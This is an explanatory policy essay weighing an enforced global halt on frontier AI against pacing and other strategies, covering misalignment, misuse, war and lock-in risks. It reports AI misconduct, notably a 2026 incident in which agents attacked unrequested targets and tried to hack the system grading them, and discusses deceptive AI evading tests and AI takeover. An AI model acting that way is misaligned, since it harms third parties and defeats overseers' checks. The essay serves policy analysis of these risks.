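# An enforced global halt to AI development: which risks it would cover and what power it would need

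## What a global halt is and why some people want one

A global halt to AI development is a proposed international ban on work that would make the most advanced AI systems more capable. Governments would adopt it by treaty, inspect one another's data centers, and stop anyone who continued the work. The ban would last until they were confident that the work could resume without catastrophe. Some supporters think that could take decades.

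*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) gives one of the fuller definitions of a global halt. The halt must bind every country, last for years at least, and cover every dangerous activity involving frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). That may include running finished systems as well as training new ones. Barnett and Scher work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that began in 2000 with technical research on AI safety and turned mainly to policy and public communication in 2023.

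### Four sources of catastrophe

Supporters propose the halt as a remedy for several dangers with different origins. Barnett and Scher list four.

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend. A sufficiently capable misaligned system might, for example, kill everyone to prevent people from building a rival AI. Barnett and Scher call this danger "loss of control", an outcome in which misaligned AI permanently disempowers humanity. Some misaligned systems, such as chatbots that lie to their users, are far too weak to disempower anybody.

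Misuse means that people cause catastrophic harm with AI, deliberately or through carelessness. The standard example is a terrorist group that makes a biological weapon with a model's help. War means a conflict between great powers that AI brings about, in which one state comes close to a capability that would cancel another's nuclear deterrent and the threatened state strikes first. Lock-in means that harmful conditions or values become permanent. A ruling group might use AI for surveillance, propaganda and policing on such a scale that nobody could remove the group from power.

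In misuse, war and most cases of lock-in, the AI does what somebody wants, unlike AI that has escaped human control. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, use this difference to rank the dangers. They think humanity could probably survive the catastrophes that people cause with AI as a tool, and they consider AI that escapes human control a greater and less reversible danger. But survival is a low bar, since people could survive under a permanent world dictatorship and have no way to end it.

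### The pessimist premise

The strongest demand for a halt comes from alignment pessimists, who expect superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks) to be misaligned and probably fatal if it is built with present methods. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, and Nate Soares, its president, write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that if anyone anywhere builds such a system with anything like current techniques and understanding, "then everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die."

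AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) presents Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, which begins with how AI systems are made. Developers don't write an AI's behavior by hand. A training process adjusts billions of numbers until the outputs look right, and developers cannot tell from those numbers what goals the system has. Training rewards behavior and shapes the underlying drives only indirectly. Evolution similarly favored ancestors who liked sweet, energy-rich food, but their descendants invented sucralose, which is sweet and has no energy in it. An AI with far more power than it had in training could likewise satisfy its own odd drives in ways far removed from human welfare. Yudkowsky and Soares think humans would lose a conflict with such an AI.

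*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) breaks this conditional claim into four subclaims that must all hold. The first is that present techniques can reach superintelligence at all. Anyone who doubts one of the four has a reason to doubt the conclusion, or at least Yudkowsky and Soares's certainty about it.

If they are right, it does not matter who builds the AI, and a careful democracy that won the race would die along with everyone else. In *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead and make sure good guys have the lead?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they answer no: "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest." They argue that present methods do not produce AIs that do what their operators intend, so a well-meaning operator has no advantage over a malicious one.

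Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, takes a very different view in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* essays. He treats superintelligence as a weapon, perhaps comparable only to nuclear arms, which a dictatorship could use to conquer the world. He also wants a long lead for safety, because a tight race leaves no time for caution. But the military part of his case works only if a superintelligence obeys its owner. The two views disagree mainly about whether the builder can control a superintelligence, and most of what they say about China, races and national projects follows from that disagreement.

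People can support a halt even if they think extinction is far from certain. Scher and colleagues share the pessimism, but they rest their policy argument on a 10 percent chance of extinction, which they call unacceptable by the standards of nuclear safety or any comparable field. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38 percent of respondents at top AI conferences gave at least a 10 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. More people accept this weaker premise, but it makes the possible harms of the halt itself more important to the decision. Someone who expects near-certain death from superintelligence can accept almost any harm to prevent it, while someone who puts the chance at 10 percent has to weigh that risk against what the halt might do.

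### Halt, pause, pacing and off switch

People in this debate often use "pause" for quite different policies. In a voluntary pause, companies agree to stop for a fixed time. A halt is enforced and has no fixed end date.

A national ban can be enforced, but only inside the country that adopts it. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that a ban by the United States and China alone would last perhaps a couple of years before someone else caught up. They add that nobody knows how far the most advanced AI of the time was from superintelligence, so a company that caught up would not necessarily have reached it. Barnett and Scher still think a national ban could be useful as a first step. It would give diplomats time to negotiate, and other governments would have reason to take it seriously because the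 country would be giving something up.

Pacing means slowing frontier development without stopping it. A regulator that examined each new model before release would have roughly this effect. The blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Pause For Thought* (2023) that this may not satisfy a pessimist, because a deceptive AI could pass the regulator's tests and a powerful enough one could be dangerous inside the test facility. A slower pace would then only delay the danger. In practice, a strict enough regulator might also halt AI development without anyone having voted for a halt. Alexander points out that after the US created its Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 1975, it took almost half a century to finish a plant begun under the new regulator.

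An off switch, as Barnett and Scher use the term, is the technical, legal and institutional capacity to shut down dangerous AI projects worldwide on demand, whether or not anyone uses it. Building this capacity is their main request, because they see too little political support for a halt itself. A halt could vary in how long it lasts and which activities it forbids. Governments using the off switch might begin with an emergency response to an immediate threat, move to a pause of months or years, and then settle into a long moratorium.

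Barnett and Scher expect the off switch to appeal to people who reject the pessimist premise, because building it commits nobody to a particular estimate of the danger. That seems right, but a working switch already needs much of the monitoring that a halt needs, because someone has to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. People who object to the surveillance in a halt will find much of it in the switch too, and Barnett and Scher admit that governments could abuse it.

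### What would stay legal

Under the version of a halt that Scher and colleagues drafted, people could keep using existing AI models, but there would be a limit on how much further training those models receive. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already taken more computation to train than the draft would allow for any new one, so the public would keep using systems that nobody could legally build again. This is partly unavoidable, because developers have released many models openly and no government can recall the copies.

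Small training runs would need no permission. Oversight would begin at about the amount of computation that sixteen Nvidia H100 chips perform in a week. Sixteen of these chips cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed the threshold by accident. Work on narrow systems, such as those for self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and industrial automation, could also continue, and the supervising body could make exceptions for safety evaluations.

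Yudkowsky and Soares describe the restriction more bluntly in another page of their supplement, *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*. They argue that because nobody knows where the dangerous threshold lies, preventing superintelligence essentially means stopping all AI research and development. They would still let existing AIs such as ChatGPT run on monitored chips.

All of these permissions depend on the halt starting early, because a later halt could safely leave less existing AI alone. Scher and colleagues based their limits on the algorithms of mid-2025. They warn that the limits would not be enough once someone had trained a model that could cause a catastrophe simply by running, or one that could automate much of AI research. Inspectors would then have to control the use of AI as well as its training.

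### From an open letter to draft treaties

The public argument took shape on March 22, 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The letter called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not do so quickly. It eventually gathered 31,810 signatures.

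Yudkowsky thought this far too little. Within days, he published an essay in TIME, *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023). He called for an "indefinite and worldwide" moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions, which governments would enforce by bombing a rogue data center if necessary.

By the autumn, the six-month pause had almost no defenders. Ben West of the Center for Effective Altruism hosted a written debate among people who already took the danger seriously, and Alexander reports that the organizers could not find a participant to argue for the letter's request, though many of them had signed it. The companies would probably need more than six months to prepare their next large models anyway. Chips would also keep improving during the pause, so developers might make a sudden jump when it ended, which looks more dangerous than gradual progress.

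Beyond that, the participants disagreed. Some wanted a pause just before AI becomes dangerous, lasting only as long as the leading laboratories' head start allowed. David Manheim wanted a regulator, with a pause until it was ready. Rob Bensinger defended a total stop. Nora Belrose opposed any pause, predicting that research would move to less careful countries and that a treaty strong enough to work would require some degree of global tyranny. Manheim concluded that most of the disagreement was about predictions, above all about how hard alignment is, and hardly about values.

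Alexander saw three obstacles to a total stop that lasts more than a few years. Countries outside the agreement would keep working, researchers would find ways to train a good model with less computation, and ordinary computers would keep getting faster. Later proposals seem to address these obstacles. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute moved from requesting a six-month pause to calling for a conditional prohibition on superintelligence. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) quotes that call. A month later, Scher and colleagues published a full model agreement that proposes pressuring non-members, limiting research into better algorithms, and supervising chip production. It would forbid the parties to build superintelligence or to permit work that materially advances toward it.

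Nobody, including its drafters, expects governments to sign it soon. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft outlines a gradual route. The United States and China would first jointly promise not to use AI for things like cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and each would begin tracking the chips on its own territory. Next, they would warn each other of major training runs. After that, they would negotiate limits on training that each side could verify, while testing inspection methods together.

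Scher and colleagues wrote the agreement mainly to address misalignment, but they also invite support from people who don't worry about misalignment, arguing that a halt would reduce misuse and the danger of war too. They acknowledge that a government could use centralized chips, monitored training and lists of researchers for authoritarian ends. Does one policy really cover every source of risk, and would the power to enforce it create a new one?

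## Why one halt is said to answer every source of risk

Supporters make two different arguments that one halt answers all four dangers, often without distinguishing them. The sufficiency argument is based on misalignment alone. If superintelligence would probably kill everyone, that is reason enough to stop, whatever anyone learns about misuse, war or lock-in. The coverage argument is that all four dangers get worse as AI becomes more capable, so a halt, which keeps AI from becoming more capable, should limit all of them.

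Scher and colleagues make both arguments in one short passage. They describe a halt as "primarily motivated by concerns about misalignment and AI takeover", and they think nothing else protects acceptably against those. They expect humanity to survive the other dangers, so they rest their own case for a halt on misalignment. For people who aren't persuaded by this sufficiency argument, they add the coverage argument that a halt would also work against the other dangers and against mass unemployment, so people may support it "even if they are not concerned with misalignment".

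Someone can accept one argument and reject the other. An engineer who expects alignment to be easy would reject the sufficiency argument but might still want a halt because of biological weapons. The two arguments also justify halts of different lengths. If misalignment is the only reason to stop, work can resume once developers know how to align a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues want a longer halt because they expect world leaders to need years to deal with concentrated power, misuse and unemployment, even if researchers solved alignment quickly. That reason for waiting comes from the coverage argument.

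### When misalignment alone is enough

The sufficiency argument has three premises: that continued development will probably end in extinction, that no milder policy lowers that probability enough, and that the halt does less harm than it prevents.

The claim about milder policies needs its own defense, because many people who fear misalignment would rather license AI companies or fund more safety research than impose a ban. Scher and colleagues reject licensing, arguing that nobody, including regulators, knows how to align advanced AI. An inspector can't enforce a safety standard if no one can tell whether a system meets it.

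Scher and colleagues are also skeptical of a plan to let AI do the alignment research. This was the goal of OpenAI's now-disbanded Superalignment team, and Anthropic's Alignment Science team has made it a main focus. The first systems at about human level may be too weak to solve the problem, while systems strong enough to solve it may already be dangerous. The researchers would also need an AI that is already aligned, or some way of getting useful work out of one that isn't. Scher and colleagues concede that the plan might work if companies were far more cautious, but they think it would be irresponsible to rely on it. This premise therefore rests on their judgment about which risks are acceptable, which is much weaker than a proof that nothing else could succeed.

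The case for a halt depends heavily on the probability of extinction without one. Suppose a halt would eliminate the risk of extinction but add a 20 percent chance of a permanent world dictatorship, which someone considers half as bad as extinction. The halt then does as much expected harm as a 10 percent chance of extinction (0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1). Someone who puts the probability of extinction at 90 percent would favor the halt, and no plausible estimate of its effect on misuse or war would change that. For someone who puts it at 10 percent, the halt's expected harm equals its benefit, so its effect on misuse and war decides the matter.

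These numbers are invented, but the pattern doesn't depend on them. The other dangers stop affecting the decision only when the probability of extinction is high enough to far outweigh them, so the sufficiency argument persuades hardly anyone except people who are already pessimists. Barnett and Scher more or less admit this. They list the difficulty of alignment and the claim that nobody wins a race to superintelligence among the assumptions that readers may dispute, and say their plans would change if the assumptions proved badly wrong.

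Scher and colleagues call even a 10 percent chance unacceptable, but they also believe that a halt carries less risk of authoritarianism than the present course does. If that is true, the risk of dictatorship counts in favor of the halt, and a 10 percent chance is more than enough to justify it. But that belief is about lock-in and has little to do with alignment. At moderate probabilities, then, the sufficiency argument relies on the coverage argument.

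### How a halt would reach the other dangers

*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) says that a halt would address loss of control, misuse, war and the concentration of power. The reasoning is that these dangers share some of their causes. Barnett and Scher say that racing, proliferation and dangerous new technology make the dangers worse.

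Racing to develop AI gives companies and governments less time to be careful or to notice that something is wrong, which raises the risk of losing control. An arms race can also start a war. Proliferation gives more people access to powerful AI, and some of them may be terrorists. It also increases the number of projects that could build a misaligned superintelligence, and each extra project makes a coordinated stop harder. New weapons designed by AI might cancel a nuclear deterrent. A halt that works removes most of the reason to race, leaves less to proliferate and slows the arrival of these weapons.

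Nobody can recall a published model, so the surest protection against misuse is not to train it. Barnett and colleagues add that the monitoring a halt requires could also restrict what people do with finished models. Supporters argue that a halt would make war less likely, because a government that can see its rival isn't building a superintelligence has less reason to strike first. They also argue that it would prevent lock-in, because nobody would have a superintelligence with which to seize permanent power.

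The point about lock-in is consistent with the pessimist premise, even though a superintelligence that obeys nobody is no use to a dictator, because the two claims concern different outcomes. If alignment fails, everybody loses control, and if it succeeds, whoever owns the superintelligence may end up ruling everybody else. Barnett and Scher list both outcomes among the ways an American superintelligence project could go wrong. A halt prevents both, so even someone who has no idea how hard alignment is can have a reason to want one, which seems to be the coverage argument's greatest strength.

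A halt's coverage is only partial, though, because it stops AI from becoming more dangerous without making existing AI less so. If a published model can already help someone make a pathogen, or if a police state already has all the software it needs for mass surveillance, a ban on better models leaves that danger roughly unchanged. How much a halt covers therefore depends on when it begins.

Someone who worries mainly about misuse might also prefer to invest in defenses, such as better protection against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Barnett and Scher are pessimistic about this because defenders would have to succeed in every field where a new weapon could cause a catastrophe, and biological weapons look much easier to make than to stop. Deterrence doesn't work on a terrorist who is willing to die. Even where defense eventually wins, Scher and colleagues expect a period when attackers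 have the new tools and defenders aren't ready. Their argument is more convincing for biology than for computer security, where they grant that hardening everything critical may eventually be possible.

Some support for the coverage argument comes from outside MIRI. In *Analysis of Global AI Governance Strategies*, Martin and colleagues (2024) compare a global moratorium with two other strategies across different levels of alignment difficulty and different amounts of time left before AI can fully replace a remote worker. They favor the moratorium when alignment is very hard and time isn't plentiful. They also see advantages in it when alignment is easier but little time is left, since it would reduce misuse, social instability and conflict between states.

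But they don't conclude that a moratorium is usually best in those easier cases. If alignment is easy and advanced AI is less than five years away, they lean toward letting the United States and its allies race ahead and police the rest of the world, and they turn to a moratorium mainly when time is extremely short. Showing that a halt would help with each danger isn't enough, because another policy might help more.

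### Four scenarios and their grades

Barnett and Scher make that comparison. They describe four paths the world might take and grade each one for each danger.

In the Off Switch and Halt scenario, governments jointly build the means to stop dangerous AI work and eventually use them. In the US National Project, the American government takes charge of AI development, keeps the technology from other countries and races to superintelligence so that it can control AI worldwide. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, in which private companies develop AI and governments seldom intervene. In Threat of Sabotage, great powers keep one another's AI weak by threatening to wreck any project that becomes too advanced.

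Barnett and Scher gave these grades in May 2025. They use "risk" to mean how likely and how severe a harm would be, taken together.

| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

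The risk of losing control is graded High in the two scenarios where somebody keeps pushing toward superintelligence without knowing how to control it. It is graded Mid in Threat of Sabotage because the threats would slow everyone down, but countries that had stopped trying to dominate one another might still build dangerous systems to make money.

Light-Touch carries a higher risk of misuse than the other scenarios. Barnett and Scher expect that companies left to themselves would openly release very capable models, while a national project would guard its models closely.

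The war grades depend on how threatened other governments would feel. An American project openly aimed at military dominance might provoke China to join the race or attack the project. A race among private companies looks more like business as usual, so it gets a Mid. Threat of Sabotage gets a High because sabotage can escalate, especially against data centers or chip factories.

None of the options is rated Low for lock-in risk. The US National Project does worst because one country would hold nearly all the power. Some people prefer Light-Touch because several competing developers might spread power more widely. Barnett and Scher doubt this, partly because they expect enormous economic inequality even with many developers. The halt gets a Mid because it requires some central control over computing. MIRI sounds more confident in its informal summary of the work from April 2026, where it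 calls the risk "relatively low" if countries build the off switch together. The risk would be higher if one country had already won a decisive advantage and then imposed the halt on everyone else.

### Why the weights seem not to matter

One option weakly dominates another if it is at least as good by every criterion and better by at least one. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, guidance for British civil servants, includes a dominance check among its standard steps. The check lets people set aside a dominated option before they argue about which criterion matters most.

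The halt is rated Low risk for loss of control, misuse and war, and Mid for lock-in. The US National Project is also Low for misuse, but High for the other three. Light-Touch is also Mid for lock-in, but High for loss of control and misuse, and Mid for war. Threat of Sabotage comes closest to the halt, with the same ratings for misuse and lock-in, but it is Mid for loss of control and High for war. The halt therefore weakly dominates all three rivals, as it is better in eight of the twelve comparisons and equal in the other four.

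This is why the ranking of dangers seems not to matter. Suppose that someone gives each danger a weight of zero or more, according to how much they care about it, and replaces the grades with numbers that go up as the risk goes up. A scenario's total is then the sum of weight times grade over the four dangers. Writing w for a weight, r for a rival's grade and h for the halt's grade, the difference between the totals is:

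rival − halt = w₁(r₁ − h₁) + w₂(r₂ − h₂) + w₃(r₃ − h₃) + w₄(r₄ − h₄)

The halt never has the worse grade, so none of the brackets is negative, and neither are the weights. The sum is therefore zero or more, and no choice of weights can put a rival ahead. This holds for any numbers assigned to the grades, as long as Low is below Mid and Mid is below High.

The halt does better than all three rivals on loss of control and on war, so it ranks first for anyone who gives either risk any weight. Someone who cared only about misuse and lock-in would rank the halt and Threat of Sabotage equally.

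For example, let Low be 1, Mid 2 and High 3. Suppose one person puts 70 percent of the weight on loss of control and another puts 70 percent on lock-in, and both put 10 percent on each of the other three dangers. For the first person, the halt scores 0.7 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1, and the same method gives the other totals.

| Scenario | 70% weight on loss of control | 70% weight on lock-in |
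|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| US National Project | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Light-Touch | 2.8 | 2.2 |
| Threat of Sabotage | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The halt has the lowest total risk for both people. The numbers are only illustrative, since Barnett and Scher never claim that High is three times as bad as Low, or that a Mid for war is as bad as a Mid for lock-in. The dominance result holds without either assumption, but the size of the halt's lead depends on both.

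On paper, the result doesn't depend on the pessimist premise either. If alignment turns out to be easy and loss of control falls to Low in every row, the halt still has no grade worse than any rival's, and it has a better grade than each of them on war. So the table supports the coverage argument even for a reader who rejects the sufficiency argument, as long as they accept the other grades.

### What the result depends on

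Little evidence supports the grades. Barnett and Scher explain that they are their own assessments and follow mainly from the general descriptions of the scenarios. They didn't survey experts or estimate probabilities, and they already favored the halt. The grades may still be right, and most of the individual reasons are sensible. But a proof that works for any weights still depends on the grades in the table being right.

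The scale also has only three grades, so a tie can hide a real difference. The halt and the US National Project both get a Low for misuse, but a government that keeps its best models in a guarded facility might do slightly better than a treaty with many members. On a finer scale, even a slight disadvantage would end the halt's dominance over the National Project, though only someone who cared about almost nothing except misuse would choose differently because of it.

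Changing the halt's lock-in grade would matter more, because the best option would then depend on which danger a person worries about most. When lock-in has 70 percent of the weight, the halt leads Threat of Sabotage by only 0.3. If the halt's lock-in grade were High, as some critics of the enforcement powers would probably say, its total would rise from 1.7 to 2.4, and both Threat of Sabotage and Light-Touch would beat it. For someone who worries mostly about loss of control, the same change would raise its total only from 1.1 to 1.2, and the halt would still win easily.

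Dominance also applies only to the options in the table, which omits some. Martin and colleagues, for example, include a strategy called Cooperative Development. National and international rules would keep trustworthy developers ahead, and those developers would use their lead to build AI that protects everyone else against misaligned or misused systems. Martin and colleagues think this strategy has the fewest built-in risks of their three and is the easiest to switch away from. If advanced AI is more than about 20 years away, they prefer it however hard alignment is.

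Barnett and Scher discuss a similar arrangement, in which the United States and China watch each other's projects and raise capabilities slowly, but only as one way Light-Touch might end. They don't give it a row in their table. They would presumably grade it badly on loss of control, because they think current science can't distinguish aligned from misaligned AI well enough for a treaty to ban one and permit the other. Even if they rated that risk High, a Low rating for lock-in would be enough to keep a halt from dominating the arrangement. The choice between the two would then depend on how much weight each risk is given.

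The top row describes a halt that governments have agreed on and that holds, but it may not be possible to bring one about. Barnett and Scher say they assume it is politically and technically feasible, and they list "Difficult to implement" among its drawbacks. Martin and colleagues also treat all their strategies as possible for the sake of comparison, but judge the moratorium the hardest of the three to get governments to adopt. On the technical side, Barnett and colleagues graded 35 measures that a halt or a similar plan might use. Eight of them, including software that monitors what chips are doing, don't yet exist even as working prototypes.

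Trying for a halt could do harm, because a failed attempt could leave the world in a different scenario from the one it started in. Scher and colleagues warn that the agreement might break down because of countries that never joined or secret projects in countries that did. Barnett and Scher think the looser arrangement between the United States and China could decay into Threat of Sabotage if one side caught the other cheating, and a halt could presumably decay in the same way.

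Suppose an attempt at a halt ends either in a lasting halt, with probability s, or in Threat of Sabotage. On the 1-to-3 scale, its expected score for war is 1 × s + 3 × (1 − s), or 3 − 2s. Light-Touch scores 2 on war, so the attempt lowers the risk of war only if s is greater than one half. The attempt does better than Light-Touch on loss of control and misuse whether it succeeds or fails. But someone who cares mostly about war and thinks a halt would probably collapse has a reason to leave things as they are. The dominance result doesn't address that concern, because it compares only finished scenarios.

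The table also has no column for the benefits that a halt would delay or lose, such as new medicines, although Barnett and Scher list slower benefits among a halt's drawbacks. Light-Touch would beat the halt in that column, so the halt would no longer dominate Light-Touch. This matters little to pessimists who expect superintelligence to kill everyone before the benefits arrive. It matters more to people who think alignment is manageable and were persuaded to support a halt by the coverage argument, because they expect that most of those benefits would arrive without one.

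## Where the order of risks still changes the policy

The policy a person should support depends partly on which of the four dangers they fear most, because capable models already exist, the great powers may refuse to stop, some dangers have less drastic remedies, and a halt would delay benefits. Without these complications, a halt would be better than the three alternatives however a person weighed the dangers.

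### Models that a halt would leave running

In September 2026, OpenAI announced that its new model GPT-6 Astra was the company's first to reach the Critical level for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A ban on new training would not change what Astra can do. The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted would allow OpenAI to keep running Astra, and a thief with a copy could use it too.

Accidents would also remain possible. In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents (AI models that carry out long tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), writes that the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system grading them. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Other companies, including Anthropic, have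 had similar but less severe incidents.

Amodei worries that within six to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A halt would help against that swarm because developers could not train the more capable models it would require. But it would not make companies' existing agents behave better, and a careless company could still give them too much access.

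Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI can probably accept these leftover risks, since today's agents are a long way from disempowering humanity. A halt does less for someone who mainly fears cyberattacks, because it would hold attackers' tools at a level that OpenAI already calls Critical and stop work on better tools for defenders. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) writes in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that one way a pause could backfire is by prolonging people's exposure to the dangers of existing AI, which more advanced AI might have helped to reduce.

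For computer security, a good reply to this is that defenders can use existing models too, and a programmer who fixes a flaw usually fixes it for good. If attackers' tools stopped improving, defenders would have a chance to catch up. The reply is weaker for biological weapons, because nobody can fix the human body's vulnerabilities in the same way.

Governments could reduce the remaining risk by controlling how people run existing models, but Scher and colleagues expect that to require more invasive measures than controls on training. Someone who puts misuse first may therefore need a more intrusive halt than a pessimist who acts early. But by late 2026 the pessimist may need one too. Scher and colleagues designed their limits for a world in which AI could not yet automate much of AI research, but Amodei thinks AI's growing ability to build its successors is the main reason progress has been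 much faster since about the summer of 2026.

### If governments refuse to stop

If the United States and China won't agree to a halt, three scenarios remain in Barnett and Scher's table. Of these, Threat of Sabotage has better grades than the US National Project for loss of control and lock-in, and the same grades for the other two risks, misuse and war.

Light-Touch is harder to rule out. Threat of Sabotage does better on loss of control (Mid against High) and misuse (Low against High), and the two have the same grade for lock-in. But Light-Touch does better on war (Mid against High). If Low counts as 1, Mid as 2 and High as 3, Light-Touch has the lower total risk only when:

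weight on war > weight on loss of control + 2 × weight on misuse

Someone who puts half the weight on war and divides the rest equally among the other dangers would be exactly indifferent. The 2 comes from the invented scale, but any numbers that keep the grades in order lead to much the same conclusion, that war has to matter more than loss of control and misuse combined. Few pessimists would accept such weights, but someone might who thinks alignment is manageable and sees war between nuclear powers as the most likely AI catastrophe.

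If the threats of sabotage also fail to hold, the choice is between the US National Project and Light-Touch. Both are rated High for loss of control, so a pessimist who cares only about that risk has no reason to prefer either. On the same scale, the national project is the better choice only if twice the weight on misuse exceeds the combined weight on war and lock-in.

Threat of Sabotage resembles Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), an idea that Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang described in *Superintelligence Strategy* in 2025. They named it by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The aim is to stop a rival before it gains a decisive military advantage from AI. If both sides believe the threats, both hold back and neither has to attack.

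Barnett and Scher doubt that this would be stable. Each government must be able to see what the other's projects are doing and disrupt them. Security at those projects therefore has to fall within a narrow range, strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models but weak enough for a rival state to get in. Better security, which would normally make everyone safer, could make the threats less credible.

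The conditions are probably easier to meet now than they will be later. Frontier training currently needs many thousands of advanced chips, which are hard to hide and easy to damage. If developers learned to train equally capable systems with far fewer chips, a rival might notice too late. Barnett and Scher see MAIM as a temporary arrangement at best, and would like governments to use a period of mutual threats to negotiate an off switch with proper verification.

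### Slowing down instead

Pacing requires less from governments than a halt, and companies can begin it themselves. Amodei used to think slowing down made little sense, because the models of 2023 were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks in a serious way. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now thinks researchers could learn a great deal from current models if they had more time. He thinks spending an "extra year or two" on alignment before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

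His September 2026 plan has three steps. Each leading company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, so they could check whether it follows its own safety practices. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government support where competition between them makes coordination legally difficult. Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips, so a slowdown doesn't let China overtake the United States.

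Other companies welcomed the proposal, at least in public. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised to admit evaluators. Elon Musk endorsed pacing too, but he thought research itself was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead hold back new capabilities from the public. However, Alberto's blog post *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected the slowdown and that China's leader, Xi Jinping, called it a "Cold War playbook".

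By early December 2026, companies had acted on part of the plan. Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He also credits the White House with a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents and an accord that recommends similar steps to the whole industry. But the blogger Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies are not giving evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property.

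To slow development, Amodei also calls in the follow-up essay for a law under which a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve future frontier models. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, safety work would be exempt and a qualified agency could extend the wait. The agency could also block models that passed certain capability thresholds without a matching improvement in safety, though Amodei proposes no values for the thresholds.

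Anthropic adopted a much shorter wait of 14 days. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) notes that the delay could grow. The company also postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and related work. According to Diario TI, Amodei presents these measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments.

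Outsiders can check very little of this. A critical blog post, TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training date and that the company decides for itself what counts as safety work. Anthropic's October filing, made before it sold shares to the public, had already mentioned a delay of more than a month. TechTrenches takes this as evidence that the delay is real, since a false statement to investors carries legal risk, but also that it wasn't new. Anthropic released two new models in November, so the slowdown has not stopped new products from reaching customers.

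Pessimists object to pacing even when companies carry it out honestly. Olle Häggström's *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) compares it to slowing from 90 to 50 km/h while driving through thick fog near the edge of the Grand Canyon. Häggström argues that the driver should stop, because at 50 the car is still heading for a cliff that nobody can see. After reading the follow-up essay, he decided that the proposal was closer to slowing to 85 km/h.

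Häggström also estimates how much delay the 14-day wait would add. If six more generations of Anthropic's models lie between the start of rapid self-improvement and the point where nobody can stop the AI, the waits add up to 84 days. With Amodei's proposed legal wait, the total would be 360 to 540 days, close to the lower end of the extra year or two Amodei asked for in September. The six generations are Häggström's guess, and he suspects the true number is lower. The calculation also assumes that companies make no other progress while they wait.

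The value of a year gained by pacing depends on how hard alignment is. If researchers are a year or two from a solution, the extra year could prevent disaster, but if they are decades away, it would only postpone it slightly. Someone who worries more about misuse can value the year even if nobody solves alignment, because hospitals and banks can use it to secure their computers.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI "infeasible and undesirable" because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, the benefits are great, and companies can build it safely. The first reason counts against stopping alone, as Häggström wants Anthropic to do, but not against a halt that also binds China. Zvi asks Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included everyone. If he would not, his disagreement with the pessimists is about safety and benefits, and a more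 reliable treaty wouldn't settle it.

### Cheaper protection against misuse

A person who mainly fears terrorists and criminals can ask for much less than a halt. Developers can control access, for example by refusing dangerous requests or giving certain capabilities only to vetted users. TechTrenches reports that Anthropic is keeping some newer models from general release until it has better classifiers, the programs that detect attempted misuse.

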